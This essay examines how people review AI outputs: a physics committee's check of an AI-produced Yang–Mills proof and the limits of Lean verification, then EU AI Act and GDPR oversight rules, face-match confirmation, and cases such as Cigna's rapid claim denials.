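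OpenAI chose the people it approached, whereas a journal editor would have chosen the reviewers, so the company had some influence over the review before it began. But it left publication of the Yang–Mills material to the committee, which is more freedom than OpenAI's embedded safety assessors have. AGMAI states that its members are unpaid. The committee did not mention payment in its statements of 3 and 25 November, so readers can't judge its financial independence from them.

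Some researchers doubted that any arrangement would satisfy everyone. Jared Duker Lichtman, a mathematician at Stanford, thought the best OpenAI could do was find the least controversial one. Xiaoyu He of Georgia Tech thought the form of release distracted from a larger concern, that AI was quickly solving fundamental problems without human contributions and producing proofs that people found hard to read and verify.

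### The Yang–Mills review

Yang–Mills theory, which dates from 1954, underlies modern particle physics, including the theory of the force that holds atomic nuclei together. Physicists have used its quantum version successfully for decades, but nobody had proved that it makes mathematical sense in four dimensions, three of space and one of time. One of the seven Millennium Prize problems is to prove this and to prove that the theory has a "mass gap", meaning that its lightest particle has a mass above zero. OpenAI's AI proved that the theory makes mathematical sense but did not settle the mass gap. Its written proof is 1,147 pages long and is accompanied by a Lean version.

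The committee consisted of David Gross, who chaired it, Michael Douglas, Arthur Jaffe, Igor Klebanov and Nikita Nekrasov. Gross shared a Nobel Prize for work on the strong nuclear force and is a permanent member of the Kavli Institute for Theoretical Physics in California. Jaffe and Witten, who had written the official description of the Millennium Prize problem together, now belonged to different groups that disagreed about how to release the solution.

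KITP's *Statement by the Yang-Mills Working Group* describes a broad task. The committee began with "pure" Yang–Mills theory, which has no quarks, but OpenAI had also announced results on quantum chromodynamics, which adds quarks, and on ways to complete the Standard Model of particle physics.

Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) said in their 3 November statement, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, that they were checking whether the definitions and the formal statement in Lean matched the standard ones in physics and mathematics, and whether the Lean version agreed with the written proof. They attached a list of their rules and procedures, and promised to publish periodic updates and to announce any release of AI-produced material a full day in advance. They hoped to release the Lean proof the following week.

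By then, mathematicians were pressing for publication. After the announcement, AGMAI had called on OpenAI to release both the written proof and the Lean proof immediately. OpenAI had said it was delaying release to finish the Lean version, but it now said that version was complete, so AGMAI saw no scientific reason to wait. On 5 November, Lausson (2026) reported that the 1,147-page written proof would come out later than the Lean proof, in *Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète* ("Under pressure from mathematicians, the physicists responsible for checking the secret proof"). A week later, the committee had affirmed the Lean version but the written proof was still unreleased, according to Linford (2026) in *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work*.

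The committee described two shortcomings on 25 November. One was that the formal theorem OpenAI had offered as the test of its claim was at first "a bit too weak" to establish that the theory in the proof was Yang–Mills theory. The proof was valid, but it could have proved less than OpenAI had announced. Douglas and colleagues wrote stronger tests, and the AI's work passed them.

A statement of this sort can be too weak. Suppose it required only that some four-dimensional quantum theory satisfy the general mathematical rules for such theories. A theory of particles that never affect one another satisfies those rules, and mathematicians have understood it for decades. Someone could use that theory to prove the statement without constructing Yang–Mills theory. A stronger statement would require something that only Yang–Mills theory has, such as the way its forces behave at very short distances.

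The other shortcoming was that the submission did not properly credit the earlier work behind its construction. Lean can't detect this, because a proof compiles whether or not it credits its sources. Only someone who knows the literature can judge credit, and that person may well have written part of it. Pearl notes that OpenAI often approached the scholars whose work its models were building on. Such reviewers are likely to notice when someone has been left out, but they also have a personal interest in who is credited.

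This is good evidence that people reviewing a machine-checked proof can find faults that the machine can't. It is weaker evidence of how reliably they do so, because nobody knows how many faults there were. The five members also issued their statements jointly, so readers can't tell from the signatures whether each reached a verdict before hearing the others.

### The dispute over withholding the proof

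Douglas and colleagues defended checking the material before releasing it. They wanted a policy they could apply to anyone. OpenAI had brought them an important claim they had neither expected nor asked for, and they felt responsible for checking such a claim before passing it on. They concluded from the weak formal statement and the missing credit that checking before release is valuable, because readers then receive the proof with an account of what it establishes. They compared this to arXiv, which holds papers for a few days while moderators look at them, and argued that their own questions were harder and needed more time.

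Their findings support checking more than they support secrecy. Outside mathematicians might have noticed the weak statement just as quickly if they could have read it. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis was public from the start, and within two days people outside OpenAI's chosen group had simplified it. The comparison is imperfect because far fewer people can follow 1,147 pages of quantum field theory. Publication also doesn't guarantee scrutiny. More than a month after OpenAI released its 722 papers, many of them had not been through Buzzard's tests.

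The committee also conceded to its critics that the group applying a policy of delay should not be the one to set it. It concluded that physicists should decide the matter in an open discussion, preferably under a professional society. Until they do, the committee will not delay any release. It therefore released all the remaining OpenAI material it held, as received, on 25 November, 30 days after OpenAI's announcement. It marked each item as unassessed, listed the problems it already knew of and promised assessments later.

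This arrangement seems better than the original. Specialists can start work at once, and everyone else can see that the committee has not yet endorsed the material. However, the label only helps people who read it, and journalists or other AI systems might leave it out when they repeat an unassessed claim.

Other researchers have sent the committee their own work on Yang–Mills theory in four dimensions. They keep control of their work and may publish whenever they like. The committee will publish its assessment of every submission it decides to review, but can't promise to review them all. It plans to recruit more experts and hold meetings to help physicists and mathematicians understand the new results.

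### How much work is left for people

Machine checking can save reviewers an enormous amount of reading. At one minute per line, a reviewer working full time would need more than a century to read the 13 million lines of code in Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The computer does nearly all of this work, but people still have to read the theorem's statement, which in this case is short and uses only familiar ideas.

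People can even verify a proof that they don't fully understand. According to slides from Lean (2026), the mathematician Peter Scholze had "small lingering doubts" about a difficult proof of his own. A team led by Johan Commelin verified and simplified it in Lean without fully understanding it, and made only minor corrections. This is a great advantage for checking, but a verified proof may still leave mathematicians with the problem that Xiaoyu He described, of knowing that a theorem is true with little idea why.

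Formal verification saves reviewers less time when a statement depends on new definitions. Lean's main library of mathematics, Mathlib, contains definitions that human experts have carefully checked, but it does not yet have everything that research mathematicians need. The Hodge conjecture, another Millennium Prize problem, takes a sentence or two to state in a textbook. Buzzard reports that a proposed Lean version of just the statement, without a proof, relies on more than 10,000 lines of code in addition to Mathlib. At a minute a line, a reviewer would need about four working weeks to read them.

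The largest example in Buzzard's post is the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The company Axiom announced a formal proof of it in 2026. The file with the statement draws on more than 250,000 lines of AI-written code, of which about 5,600 contain the relevant definitions. Reviewers can leave the other 98% to the kernel. But reading the 5,600 lines at a minute each would take 93 hours, and a mistake in one of them could change what the theorem means without the kernel detecting it. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional cases on the list.

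A few such theorems can account for almost all the review time. Suppose that a tenth of the 290 theorems with code in OpenAI's October release took 93 hours each to review, and that the others took ten minutes each because their statements used only Mathlib definitions. The 29 hard ones would take about 2,700 hours and the 261 easy ones about 44. To reduce that time, reviewers would need fewer new definitions to read or a quicker way to check them, and proving theorems faster would not help.

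Reviewers need to check a shared definition only once, for the first theorem that uses it. Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes a workshop at which mathematicians completed a formal proof of the prime number theorem, which is more than a century old. The participants added definitions and intermediate results to Lean's library, and later proofs will take less work because researchers can reuse them.

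AI-written libraries could undo some of this benefit by growing faster than people can read them. People control the roadmap for Tau Ceti, the library behind Axiom's proof. The roadmap describes what the library should contain, and human reviewers approve changes to it. AI systems help find the proofs, and the kernel verifies them. The project does not aim to curate mathematics as carefully as Mathlib does. Reviewing a roadmap takes far less time than reviewing the resulting code, but a sound roadmap can still lead to a wrong definition.

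Sometimes a successful proof is evidence that the definitions are right. Buzzard considers the proof of the classification by far the strongest evidence that Axiom's statement is correct. If the code had defined one of the sporadic groups wrongly, the real group would have been missing from the list, the theorem would have been false, and nobody could have proved it. This reasoning works only for mistakes that make a theorem false. If a definition were so loose that it let every group onto the list, the theorem would still be true, but it would be worthless.

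Reviewers can also test a definition without reading it, by asking for proofs that the defined object has properties the real one must have. The largest sporadic group, the Monster, has about 8 × 10⁵³ elements, and no other finite simple group has the same number. A formal proof that the group in the code is simple and has the right number of elements would therefore identify it as the Monster, and the statement to be proved would fit on a few lines. Testing all 26 sporadic groups this way could spare reviewers from reading a large part of the 5,600 lines.

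Tests are harder to choose for an object like quantum Yang–Mills theory, which nobody had constructed before, because reviewers can't look up a number that identifies it. The committee had to decide which properties a theory must have to count as quantum Yang–Mills theory, which required physicists who knew what the theory was for.

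## What the law requires and whether reviewers can refuse

The Yang–Mills committee could tell OpenAI that its test was too weak, and it decided for itself when to publish. But most people who review AI outputs work for the organisation that wants to use them. Whether they can refuse an output depends on their employer and, increasingly, on the law. The European Union has some of the most detailed rules.

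### What the AI Act asks of providers and deployers

The EU's AI Act places most of its demands on "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job, a loan or asylum. It divides responsibility between the provider, which develops the system or sells it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it.

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The provider must enable overseers to understand what the system can and can't do, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, and "remain aware" of automation bias. Overseers must also be able to override any output, decide not to use the system, and stop it safely.

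Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, write that the Act seems to be the first EU law to name a cognitive bias, but they doubt that it will do enough. The duty falls on the provider, while the deployer controls many causes of automation bias, such as how an office organises and motivates its staff. The duty is also hard to enforce. To show that an overseer deferred too much, an authority would need to know the right decision, which in many cases nobody knows. An authority could test overseers on cases with known answers, but Article 14 does not require this. Awareness may not help much either, since a general warning barely reduced errors in one of the experiments on automation bias.

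Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the support they need. Deployers must also monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. If they have reason to think the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, they must stop using it and inform the authorities. But Article 26 leaves deployers free to organise their own staff and sets no minimum time per case, so a bank could appoint a well-trained overseer with full authority and give that person 500 loan decisions a day to review.

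A regulator can easily see whether a company has appointed and trained an overseer. As Bauer (2026) points out in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, it is much harder to see whether that person could really reverse a decision. Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, cites draft European Commission guidelines on which systems count as high-risk. Under these guidelines, a company can't escape the high-risk category by adding a person who can't overturn the output.

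None of these duties applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, partly because the technical standards that companies need were late. For systems used in areas such as hiring, credit and biometric identification, the start date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, it moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly. The law firm Cooley notes that this exemption also covers new units of an old model, so a provider could keep selling an unchanged design. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

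### Two people to confirm one face

Article 14(5) sets a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, which identifies people at a distance, typically by comparing faces in camera footage with a database. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it. The rule does not cover passport gates, which check only whether travellers are who they claim to be. EU or national law can waive the requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum if lawmakers consider it disproportionate.

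Comparing unfamiliar faces is harder than most people expect. In 2014 the psychologist David White and colleagues asked Australian passport officers to compare photographs with people standing in front of them. The officers accepted 14% of the photographs that showed someone else and rejected 6% of the genuine ones. In further tests they did no better than students, and more experienced officers were no more accurate.

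Suppose two such officers must both confirm a match. They would both accept about 2% of the wrong photographs if their mistakes were independent, but nearly 7% if their mistakes had a correlation of 0.4. They would also reject up to 12% of the genuine matches, because either officer could reject one alone. Rejecting more genuine matches in order to accept fewer false ones is sensible where a false match could send someone to prison.

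The work described in Article 14(5) is probably harder than this test. Face-recognition software picks out the most similar faces in a large database, so even its wrong answers look right, as the fingerprint search did in the Mayfield case. In a 2015 experiment, White and colleagues gave participants lists of faces that such software had selected from passport records. The participants made errors on more than half of the searches for adults. Passport officers who used the software every day did no better than students, but specially trained facial examiners did 20 percentage points better. The Act's requirement of competence may therefore matter as much as its requirement of two people.

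A second person can still help. Dowsett and Burton found in 2015 that pairs who worked together matched faces more accurately than individuals, mainly because they adopted the better partner's answers. But two people who discuss a match have arguably not verified it separately. In 2018 Phillips and colleagues found that averaging two examiners' ratings improved accuracy, but combining one examiner with the best algorithm improved it more. The examiners and the algorithm in that study judged the faces independently, unlike a person who confirms an algorithm's match.

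In 2020, Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin asked 376 volunteers to rate how similar pairs of faces were. Some saw a label stating that a computer or another person had already judged the pair to be the same person or different people. The labels shifted ratings by about one step on the scale, whichever source they named. Volunteers could tell matching pairs from non-matching ones equally well with or without labels, but a "same" label made them readier to call any pair a match. Two verifiers who both see the system's match would both be readier to confirm it, even if they never spoke to each other.

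The Act does not define "separately". According to *Recital 73*, part of the law's explanatory text, as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, the two people may work for the same organisation, and one may be the person operating the system. The recital adds that it could be enough for the system to record their verifications automatically. Article 12, reproduced by ai-act-law.eu, requires the logs to identify who took part. But two names in a log don't show whether the second person made their own careful comparison or just clicked "confirm" after seeing the first person's result.

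A deployer that wanted truly separate judgements could use blind verification, as some forensic laboratories do, and mix in similar faces the system had rejected. This would add work, and the recital warns against unnecessary burdens and delays.

American police have sometimes failed to check face-recognition matches properly. In January 2025 *The Washington Post* reported that police had wrongly arrested at least eight people after a match, having skipped basic steps, such as checking an alibi, that could have cleared them. These cases don't show how often human checks fail, because nobody counts the false matches that officers correctly discard.

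One of the eight was Robert Williams, whom Detroit police arrested in January 2020 on suspicion of stealing watches. Software had matched an image from the shop's security video to his old driving-licence photograph. A security contractor who had seen the theft only on the video then picked him out of a photographic line-up. She was repeating the software's comparison with the same images, so her choice was not independent evidence. Williams was in the line-up only because the software had found that he resembled the man in the video.

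Detroit paid Williams $300,000 in 2024. It also agreed that police would not arrest anyone based on a face-recognition match alone, or on a line-up that followed directly from one. The agreement is stricter in one respect than Article 26, which forbids police to take a decision that harms someone legally "based solely" on a face-recognition search of recorded footage. Police could argue that a line-up like the one in Detroit satisfied that rule.

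### Meaningful intervention under the GDPR

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company may still make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. If it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

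Article 22 does not apply if a person really makes the decision, but if a machine makes it, someone may have to reconsider it on request. Under 2017 guidelines from European data protection authorities, a token gesture does not count as human involvement. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied this idea to Uber in 2023. The company had deactivated several drivers' accounts for suspected fraud and argued that its staff had reviewed the cases. The court rejected this argument and described the human involvement as little more than symbolic.

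The SCHUFA judgment extended Article 22 to a company that leaves the final decision to someone else. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates scores that predict whether people will repay their debts. After a bank refused a loan to someone with a poor score, SCHUFA argued that the bank had made the decision. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. The court reasoned that applicants would otherwise have a gap in their protection, because SCHUFA would not have to explain the score and the bank could not explain a score it had not calculated.

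After SCHUFA, a bank clerk's sign-off does not make a decision human if the clerk merely follows the score. But the court did not specify how a lender could show that its staff relied on the score less heavily. A high rate of agreement between clerks and the score would not settle the matter. Better evidence would include what the clerk examined, how long the review took, and whether the clerk noticed scores known to be wrong.

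The European Commission has proposed loosening Article 22. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, objected that this would replace a general ban on automated decisions with rules that make them easier. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by the digital rights network EDRi, reports that an early draft from the member states appeared to remove the change. On 21 October, the Council of the EU announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026) that the member states had agreed a negotiating position on the wider package. Cornelißen's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) reports that the European Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027 and that any line could change before the final agreement. Until then, the current Article 22 applies.

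Britain has already relaxed its rules on solely automated decisions. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 permits a wider range of them, with safeguards, but keeps tighter limits on those that rely on sensitive data such as health records. It defines a solely automated decision as one without "meaningful human involvement", so British companies will also have to work out how much review is enough.

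### Claims denied in 1.2 seconds

Many US states require an insurer's doctor to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. In March 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported how the health insurer Cigna did this. A system called PXDX checked whether the test or procedure on each claim was on Cigna's list of those accepted for the patient's diagnosis. If it was not, the system proposed a denial, which a company doctor had to sign.

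Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, according to internal documents. One doctor handled about 60,000 in a month, which would allow less than ten seconds per claim even if the doctor spent 160 hours on nothing else. A former Cigna doctor told ProPublica that doctors could submit 50 denials at a time without opening the patients' files.

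Cigna replied that PXDX was a simple sorting tool rather than AI, and that it helped pay doctors faster. It also said the reviews took place after treatment, so no patient went without care. Patients could still receive a bill, however. ProPublica reported that Cigna expected only about 5% of them to appeal, so complaints would never have revealed most wrong denials.

Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. In March 2025 a federal judge dismissed parts of the case but let other claims proceed, including the claim that using PXDX broke the terms of health plans that promised a decision by a medical director. The judge found these claims plausible but did not decide whether Cigna had broken the law.

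A California law in force since January 2025 requires a physician or another qualified professional, rather than an AI system, to decide whether care is medically necessary. Doctors already signed Cigna's denials, so specifying who decides is not enough. The reviewer also needs the patient's file and time to read it.

### Does required oversight do more harm than good?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies and argued that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies expect. He says an ineffective policy can be worse than none, because it reassures the public and lets a government adopt an algorithm it could not otherwise justify, even if it is unfair or inaccurate.

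Madeleine Clare Elish focuses more on what happens to the reviewer. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she compares the human operator of an automated system to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The operator takes the blame for failures over which they had little control, and this protects the technology and its maker. Her examples include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France Flight 447.

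The case of a self-driving Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 partly fits this description. Prosecutors did not charge the company, but the safety driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Federal investigators found that she had been looking at her phone, so she was not simply a scapegoat. But they also faulted Uber for doing too little to address the inattention that automation encourages. The company had recently cut the number of people in each test car from two to one.

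Green's conclusion about people's abilities is too broad if it means that reviewers never catch a machine's errors. In the Swedish screening study, radiologists who could not see the AI's results flagged 18 cancers that it had missed. A person can also listen to an applicant explain why a record is wrong, when the error can't be found in a fixed set of data. These are reasons to find out which kinds of oversight work, as Green's proposal would require. Before a government agency adopted an algorithm, it would have to justify using one and provide evidence that the planned oversight works. The public would then have a chance to review and approve the plan.

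An agency could provide this evidence by planting errors and measuring how many its reviewers catch. To limit the cost, Langer and colleagues suggest starting with a checklist and running an experiment only if the checklist leaves doubt. They warn that without concrete standards almost any arrangement could count as compliant, since a company can always argue afterwards that it chose the best option. Laux and Ruschemeier want the standards that will accompany the AI Act to refer to current research on automation bias, which would make that argument harder to defend.

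Small organisations may not be able to afford testing before deployment, and reviewers who know they are being tested may be more careful than usual. Results may also stop being valid when the caseload grows or the developer updates the model, and nobody has settled how often to repeat the test.

It is also unclear what an agency should have to prove. If it must show that its reviewers catch the AI's errors, it might have to reject a system that, even without correction, makes better decisions than people do. If it only has to show that people and AI together do better than the current procedure, as in the breast screening trials, it could adopt a system whose reviewers add nothing. That could be reasonable, but the agency should then justify the system by its accuracy and not by the presence of a reviewer.

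Bauer proposes that providers back their claims about human oversight by promising to pay the client if the service fails. A provider whose human fallback was only for show could not afford to make that promise. The payment would have to exceed the client's loss because some failures are hard to prove. If a client could prove only half of them, each payment would have to be twice the loss to compensate the client fully on average. Courts in some countries might refuse to enforce such a large payment, and Bauer knows of no court that has accepted preserving human skill as a reason to enforce one. The contract would also protect the client rather than the person whose loan or job application the system rejected.

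Meeting Elish's objection would require matching responsibility to control. Articles 14 and 26 partly do this by placing the duties on providers and deployers rather than on the individual overseer. EU countries must also adopt new product liability rules by 9 December 2026. Bauer notes that these rules can require companies to disclose evidence and, in some circumstances, let courts presume that a product was defective. They cover harms such as injury and damaged property, but not an unfair refusal of credit. Neither law prevents an employer from blaming its reviewer internally.

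### What refusal takes in practice

A reviewer can refuse an output only if nothing goes out without their approval. If a claims system releases every decision at the end of the day unless someone objects, a reviewer who runs out of time has in effect approved the rest. Unreviewed items should wait or go to someone else. Managers may have good reason to overrule a reviewer, but they should have to do it in writing and under their own name, so that whoever makes a bad decision is responsible for it. Under such a rule, the Challenger engineers' objections might have reached the people who decided to launch.

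Refusing a single output is also different from stopping the system. A reviewer who finds the same fault in ten outputs needs a way to suspend the whole process, or at least to make someone more senior decide quickly whether to suspend it. Article 26 requires the deployer to suspend a dangerous system but gives the overseer no personal right to insist that the deployer do so.

Reviewers also need protection when they disagree with the machine. In 2023 the health news site STAT reported that a UnitedHealth subsidiary had told employees to keep patients' stays in rehabilitation within 1% of the length an algorithm predicted. Employees who missed the target could be disciplined or fired. For a predicted stay of 17 days, 1% is about four hours. If the target applied to the average rather than to each patient, an employee who approved a longer stay for one patient would have had to shorten another's.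 The company said that the algorithm was only a guide and did not decide coverage.

A limit on how many outputs reviewers may reject also limits how many faulty ones they can catch. If 5% of outputs are faulty and reviewers may reject only 1% of outputs, even a perfect reviewer can stop no more than one faulty output in five. Managers should therefore judge reviewers on whether their decisions were right, using planted errors or later outcomes, and not on how often they reject outputs. The AI Act extends the EU's whistleblower protections to people who report breaches of the Act. Rejecting many outputs is not reporting a breach, so protection for a reviewer who does this would have to come from an employment contract or company policy.

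The time a reviewer needs depends on what they must consult. In *If your AI risk register says ‘human review', send it back*, Hopkins, a British public-sector practitioner, describes a court case in which AI-generated transcripts carried a real transcriber's name and signature, although she had not made them. The opposing lawyers obtained an independent transcript, found 39 discrepancies and contacted the transcriber. Nobody could have found these problems by reading the document more closely. Hopkins also warns that if a tool saves ten minutes of drafting but an experienced colleague spends 15 minutes checking the result, the work has moved to that colleague rather than disappeared. An institution that allows time only for drafting will leave its reviewers short of time.

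A record of an override should include more than the reviewer's decision. *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, a post on the European Commission's Futurium forum, gives the example of a clinician who overrides a confident AI recommendation. Six months later, the hospital should be able to show what the clinician saw, how confident the AI was and which model version produced the recommendation. The same details are worth keeping when the clinician accepts a recommendation, since wrong approvals reveal more about automation bias than overrides do. The Act's minimum period for keeping logs, six months, will often be too short. In breast screening, for example, a missed cancer may not come to light for two years.

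The record also has to identify the exact version the reviewer approved. Hopkins describes a Florida lawyer who told a court that he had found invented cases in an AI-generated draft and prepared a corrected version. The uncorrected draft reached the court. Software can prevent this by attaching the approval to one file and cancelling the approval if anyone changes or replaces that file.
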